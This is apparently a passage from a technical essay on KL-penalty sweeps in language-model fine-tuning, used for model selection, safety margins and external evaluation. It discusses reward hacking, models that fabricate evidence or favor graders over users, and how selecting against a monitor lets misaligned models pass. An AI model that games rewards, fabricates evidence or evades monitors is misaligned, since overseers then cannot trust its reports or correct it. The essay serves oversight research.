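The variation between seeds shows whether the difference is larger than chance. Chaudhry counted a difference as an effect only if it exceeded twice the pooled standard deviation between seeds and had the same direction on a second test. By this rule, a 3.7-percentage-point gain from more varied training problems counted as an effect for one training method, but a 4.4-point gain did not for GRPO, because its results varied more. Evaluating the same trained model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points.

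Three seeds give a poor estimate of this variation. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the measured one. Pooling the variation over all 11 strengths narrows the range to between 0.8 and 1.4 times, if the variation is similar at every strength. Near a transition it probably differs, so extra seeds are most valuable there.

The evaluator can tell a jump from a steep curve by training three seeds at β = 0.088, halfway between the two strengths on a logarithmic scale. If the log-odds rise linearly with t, the expected rate is about 11%, so rates of 9%, 12% and 13% would fit a smooth curve. Rates of 2%, 3% and 61% would mean that only some runs learn the behavior. Their average of 22% describes none of the models, so the evaluator should report the share of seeds that learned the behavior at each strength.

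If all three seeds stay at 2%, the change lies between 0.088 and 0.0625, and the evaluator can halve the interval again. A finite sweep can't prove that a curve is discontinuous, because a smooth curve can be arbitrarily steep if the behavior is rare enough in the reference policy.

The way an evaluator scores a behavior can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose an exploit has five steps and counts only if all five succeed. As the success rate of each step rises from 50% to 90%, the exploit rate rises from 3% to 59%. Plotting the success rate of individual steps, or the average log-probability of a known exploit, would show the gradual change.

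## Using a path for oversight and model selection

A developer who knows where behaviors appear and disappear along a path could use that knowledge to choose β, to state how far a released model is from unwanted behavior, to work out what causes a behavior, and to anticipate the effects of further training. Each use depends on assumptions that can fail. More generally, a developer who picks the model with the cleanest test results risks choosing one whose misbehavior the tests miss.

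### Choosing β

The simplest way to choose β is to score every model in a sweep on validation prompts and take the best. Statisticians who choose a penalty for the lasso often prefer the *one-standard-error rule*, which takes the strongest penalty whose validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. *A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression* (2019) explains that the error curve is itself an estimate, so small differences near its minimum mean little, and the rule chooses the simpler model when errors are that close. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) credits an early use to Breiman and colleagues, who found in 1984 that the rule made regression trees more stable. In fine-tuning, the counterpart of a simpler model is one closer to the reference policy.

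In the following invented example, a developer scores five models on the same 1,000 prompts. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline response. The last column shows how many of ten repeat runs at each strength produced a model that fabricates evidence in more than 1% of responses.

| β | Win rate | Responses with fabricated evidence | Repeat runs above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
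| 0.4 | 55% | 0.1% | 0 of 10 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.1% | 0 of 10 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 0.2% | 0 of 10 |
| 0.05 | 64% | 0.8% | 3 of 10 |
| 0.025 | 62% | 21% | 10 of 10 |

The highest win rate is at β = 0.05, next to the jump in fabrication. Its standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the one-standard-error rule accepts any model with a win rate of at least 62.5% and selects β = 0.1. The developer gives up one percentage point of win rate and stays further from the jump.

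But the rule doesn't account for fabrication, so this is partly luck. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error would be 0.5 points and the rule would select 0.05. Measuring quality more precisely would therefore move the choice towards the jump. *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019) notes that little is known about the models this rule selects, except that they are sparser. In one of its simulations, they were half the size of the models with the lowest error.

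The original rule also doesn't account for all the models having answered the same prompts. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) uses a modified version that allows for such correlations, because the original left out too many real resonances in nuclear data. In the table, whether 0.1 qualifies depends on how often one of the models at 0.1 and 0.05 wins on a prompt where the other loses. If this happens on 150 prompts, the standard error of the one-point gap is 1.2 points and 0.1 still qualifies, but if it happens on only 50, the standard error is 0.7 points and 0.1 no longer does.

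A safer approach is to set a limit on fabrication first, then take the highest-scoring model that meets it. The model trained at strength 0.05 meets a 1% limit, but three of its ten repeat runs don't, so training at that strength is unreliable.

*Stability selection* also repeats the fit. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) developed it in *Stability Selection* for problems such as choosing variables with the lasso. They fit the model many times, each time to a random half of the data, and record the share of fits that select each variable at each λ. Plotting these shares against λ gives a *stability path*. They keep every variable whose share reaches a cutoff somewhere on the path, instead of choosing one λ.

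They tested this on data from 115 samples of a bacterium, using the activity of 4,088 genes to predict vitamin B2 production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, so the shuffled genes could only be noise. The lasso model chosen by cross-validation included 14 of the shuffled genes. On the stability path, four of the six real genes ranked above all the shuffled ones, and all six did when they added some randomness to the lasso itself.

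Meinshausen and Bühlmann also prove a limit on the expected number of false selections:

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p},$$

where p is the number of variables, π is the cutoff and q is the average number of variables that enter anywhere on the path. With 4,088 variables, a cutoff of 90% and q = 20, the limit is 0.12. With eight behaviors and q = 2, it is 0.63, which is too high to be much use. The proof also assumes that all the noise variables are equally likely to enter.

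A more serious mismatch is that stability selection guards against false discoveries, whereas a safety evaluator worries more about missing a behavior. A behavior that appears in two of ten runs would fall below any usual cutoff, yet about one in five models trained this way would have it. An evaluator should therefore use a low cutoff and publish the share of runs that show each behavior. Even if a behavior appears in none of ten runs, up to 26% of runs could still learn it, at 95% confidence. A later variant of stability selection, in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), draws the halves in complementary pairs. A developer could do the same with preference data by training one model on each half of every split.

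### Reporting a margin

A developer could also report how far the released model is from the nearest entry point. In the table, a model released at β = 0.1 is a factor of two to four from the 1% entry point for fabrication. An ordinary test result doesn't show this distance, because a model just short of a jump can pass as easily as one far from it.

On the ideal path, this distance has an exact meaning for further training on the same reward, because a second round at β = 0.1, with the released model as the new reference policy, is equivalent to halving β. For other kinds of training, the same distance can mean very different things. Suppose two behaviors both reach 1% at β = 0.05, each with a constant reward gap, and the developer releases the model at β = 0.1. Later fine-tuning on something else adds 2 to the log-odds of both behaviors, multiplying their odds by about 7.4.

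| Reference probability | Rate in released model | Rate after later fine-tuning | Log-odds distance to 1% at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.32% | 2.3% | 1.2 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0003% | 0.002% | 8.1 |

The margin in β is the same for both behaviors, but only the first crosses the 1% level. The distance in log-odds is more informative, although it is hard to measure for a behavior too rare to show up in tests.

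A margin can also disappear on new prompts. On the ideal path, the entry point is proportional to the extra reward that the behavior earns. On prompts where this extra reward is twice as large, an entry point of 0.05 becomes 0.1, which is the released model's position on the path. Developers should therefore report margins for separate groups of prompts as well as the average.

There is little evidence that distance in β predicts how a model responds to later training. The closest experiment is the DPO study by Sahoo and colleagues, where a stronger first-stage penalty was associated with more reward hacking later, although flaws in the design make this weak evidence. The more strongly penalized models also gave responses closer to the reward models' training data, yet the average disagreement among the three reward models' scores rose from 1.80 at the lowest β to 2.09 at the highest.

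A direct test would be to take models with different margins from one sweep, fine-tune them all on the same new data, and see whether those with larger margins take longer to show the behavior. Until someone does this, a margin is best treated as specific to the original reward and prompts.

### Diagnosing a behavior

The shape of a behavior's curve can suggest where the behavior comes from and what to change.

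| Pattern along the path | Likely source | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the reference policy and at every strength | Pretraining or supervised fine-tuning | Change that data, or penalize the behavior in the reward |
| Rare in the reference policy and more common as β falls | The reward | Correct the reward, with a stronger penalty in the meantime |
| Common only when there is a penalty, and rare in the reference policy | Possibly the penalty itself | Change the reference policy or the KL estimator |

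If a developer responds to all three by raising β, only the reward-driven behavior is sure to become rarer. A very strong penalty will move a behavior that the reference policy shows in 5% of responses back towards 5%, not below it. A behavior that the penalty causes could become more common.

The best objection is that a curve doesn't establish a cause. A band at intermediate strengths can come from the reward alone, as it would in the earlier example if there were no invented sources. The training method can also change a curve, as the learning rate did in the multiplication task.

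The developer can address this by intervening on the penalty or the reward. To test whether the penalty is responsible, the developer can train a model without one and stop it at the same KL. If the behavior is absent from that model, the penalty is the most likely cause. This test would be worth running for unfaithful reasoning about hacks, which was more common in the Olmo models at β = 0.02 than at β = 0. To test the reward, the developer can correct a suspected flaw and retrain at the same β. The path can help the developer choose which of these runs to do first.

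### Warning of what stronger optimization would bring

On the ideal path, a model trained with a weak penalty shows what more optimization against the same reward would produce. There is some evidence that more optimization brings out new problems, though it comes from models changing over the course of training rather than from a sweep over β. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favored graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed.

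The next model, however, will usually have a different reference policy and a different reward. Suppose an exploit earns 1 more unit of reward than anything else and has a reference probability of one in a billion. It reaches 50% probability at β = 0.048. If a more capable reference policy produces it once in a thousand responses, the 50% point moves to β = 0.145. A behavior that appears today only under a very weak penalty could therefore appear at an ordinary strength in the next model. The warning is useful for this reason, but the β at which the behavior appeared doesn't carry over.

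Weakly penalized models may also collapse into gibberish or repetition before they show any behavior a better-trained model would have. It seems most sensible to treat their failures as a list of things to test for. The failures can also provide realistic examples for checking whether a monitor would catch the same exploits later. A clean result from these models is much weaker evidence than a failure, because training may never have found the exploit.

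### Selecting against a monitor

A monitor is a system that flags misbehavior. Choosing the model it flags least is a form of optimization against the monitor. Whether this does harm depends on why the models misbehave.

Suppose 20% of the models in a sweep are misaligned, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. If the developer discards every flagged model, the share that is misaligned falls from 20% to 2.6%.

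Suppose a flaw in the reward has made all 11 models in the sweep misaligned. If the monitor misses each one independently with a probability of 10%, there is a 69% chance that at least one passes. With 33 models, the chance is 97%. Any passing model the developer releases will be misaligned. Finding a model that passes is then almost no evidence of alignment, because a large enough sweep would have produced one anyway.

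Choosing one of 11 models applies far less optimization pressure than training against the monitor. The choice conveys at most log 11, or 2.4 nats, of information, whereas training can exploit the monitor's mistakes over thousands of updates. But a developer who changes the recipe and repeats the sweep until a model passes is also optimizing against the monitor, only more slowly.

Comparing neighboring models on the path is a partial defense, because they should behave similarly. If a model passes but both its neighbors are flagged, the check probably missed a problem. If the developer accepts a model only when a neighbor also passes, the chance of accepting a model from the all-misaligned sweep falls from 69% to 9%. The 9% figure holds only if misses are independent, but neighboring models may well hide the same behavior in the same way.

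Other precautions don't depend on that assumption. The developer can use a second monitor, preferably one that works differently, only on the chosen model. The developer can also report how many models failed, and look for the cause of a failure instead of moving to the next β.

### Inflated scores

Even with a perfect judge, the best of many scores is usually too high. If 11 models are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score will exceed the true value by 2.4 points on average. A bound of the kind Aouad and colleagues use for the best of many normal draws limits this average to at most 3.3 points. Using the same prompts for every model reduces the problem because the models then share some of the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the highest score is 1.1 points too high on average.

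The lowest measured behavior rate is too low for the same reason. If all 11 models misbehave in 0.5% of responses and the evaluator samples 1,000 from each, the lowest measured rate will average about 0.2%.

Researchers can answer this objection by testing the chosen model again on fresh prompts and reporting only the new result. This removes the inflation due to chance and takes little compute compared with training, but it doesn't correct systematic errors. For example, a monitor that can't detect an exploit will miss it on the fresh prompts too.

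### KL and harm

KL measures how much a model has changed, not whether the change is harmful, so selecting the model with the lower KL can favor a harmful change over a harmless one. For example, raising the rate of an exploit from 0.1% to 5% can take as little as 0.15 nats. If the reference policy uses American spelling in half of its responses, teaching it to do so in all of them takes 0.69 nats, so the model with the exploit would be selected.

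KL only shows where a model is on the path, so evaluators have to judge its safety from behavior rates, which cover only the behaviors that someone has thought to measure.

### Keeping weakly regularized models

A sweep may leave the developer with several models that cheat, deceive or help with dangerous requests. Someone could steal them, or an employee could use one by mistake. Developers already keep models with similar risks, though. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside experts "helpful-only" models, which answer even harmful requests, and models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI requires strict security measures for this access. A sweep would add more models that need such protection.

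The developer could instead delete the riskiest weights after testing and keep the sampled responses, their token probabilities and the training recipe. But nobody could then test those models for a newly discovered behavior, and outsiders could not check the original results. Deletion achieves less for open-weight models. If the reference policy and the tuned model are both public, anyone can mix them to approximate a model trained with a weaker penalty.

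### What developers publish

Researchers at AI developers have published KL sweeps for experimental models. Liu and colleagues describe two early examples. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that models further from the reference policy earned more reward but wrote less natural text. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization models to different KL distances and had people evaluate the summaries, which got better and then worse as the distance grew. It is less clear whether any developer has published a β sweep for a model it has released as a product.

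Outside evaluators have had access to some unreleased models. OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates. Four developers gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. However, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. It adds that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

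### What the new evaluator agreements cover

In fall 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began placing evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that tests of the final checkpoint miss problems that arise earlier in development. For studying a regularization path, it matters whether evaluators can examine models trained at other strengths as well as checkpoints from the released model's training run.

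Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), the team has six members and about the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic's earlier post *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can "watch models take shape in training", which suggests that they can see checkpoints. They could presumably also see alternative models that Anthropic has already trained, but this access is not enough for a sweep if some of the models it requires have not been trained.

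OpenAI's agreements are narrower. The company announced them in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research gets selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints, and compute for its own tests. METR can sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The quoted terms cover intermediate models but do not mention models trained at other KL strengths.

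A third evaluator, the nonprofit lab Transluce, gets six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce can ask for more access, and it will report what OpenAI refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator might learn from those messages which penalty strengths the company tried and why it rejected them. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

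Publishing the results of a sweep could be harder than obtaining them. Transluce cannot publish findings about internal-only models, which would probably include every model in a sweep except the released one. The sample contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 also treat the outputs of unreleased "versions and snapshots" as confidential. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which might well include a detailed account of β and the reward.

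Publishing a margin would reveal much less. A developer could report the behavior, the prompts, the rate in the released model and the number of times the penalty can be halved before the rate crosses a stated level, without revealing β or the reward. To check the claim, an evaluator would need the right to request a few training runs, including one at half the released model's penalty strength. An evaluator without that right could still approximate the half-penalty model by mixing token probabilities from the reference policy and the released model, if both were available, although this kind of extrapolation has been unreliable. Many reasoning models are trained without a KL penalty, so they have no β to halve. For these models, the closest substitute would be behavior rates for checkpoints at several measured KL distances.
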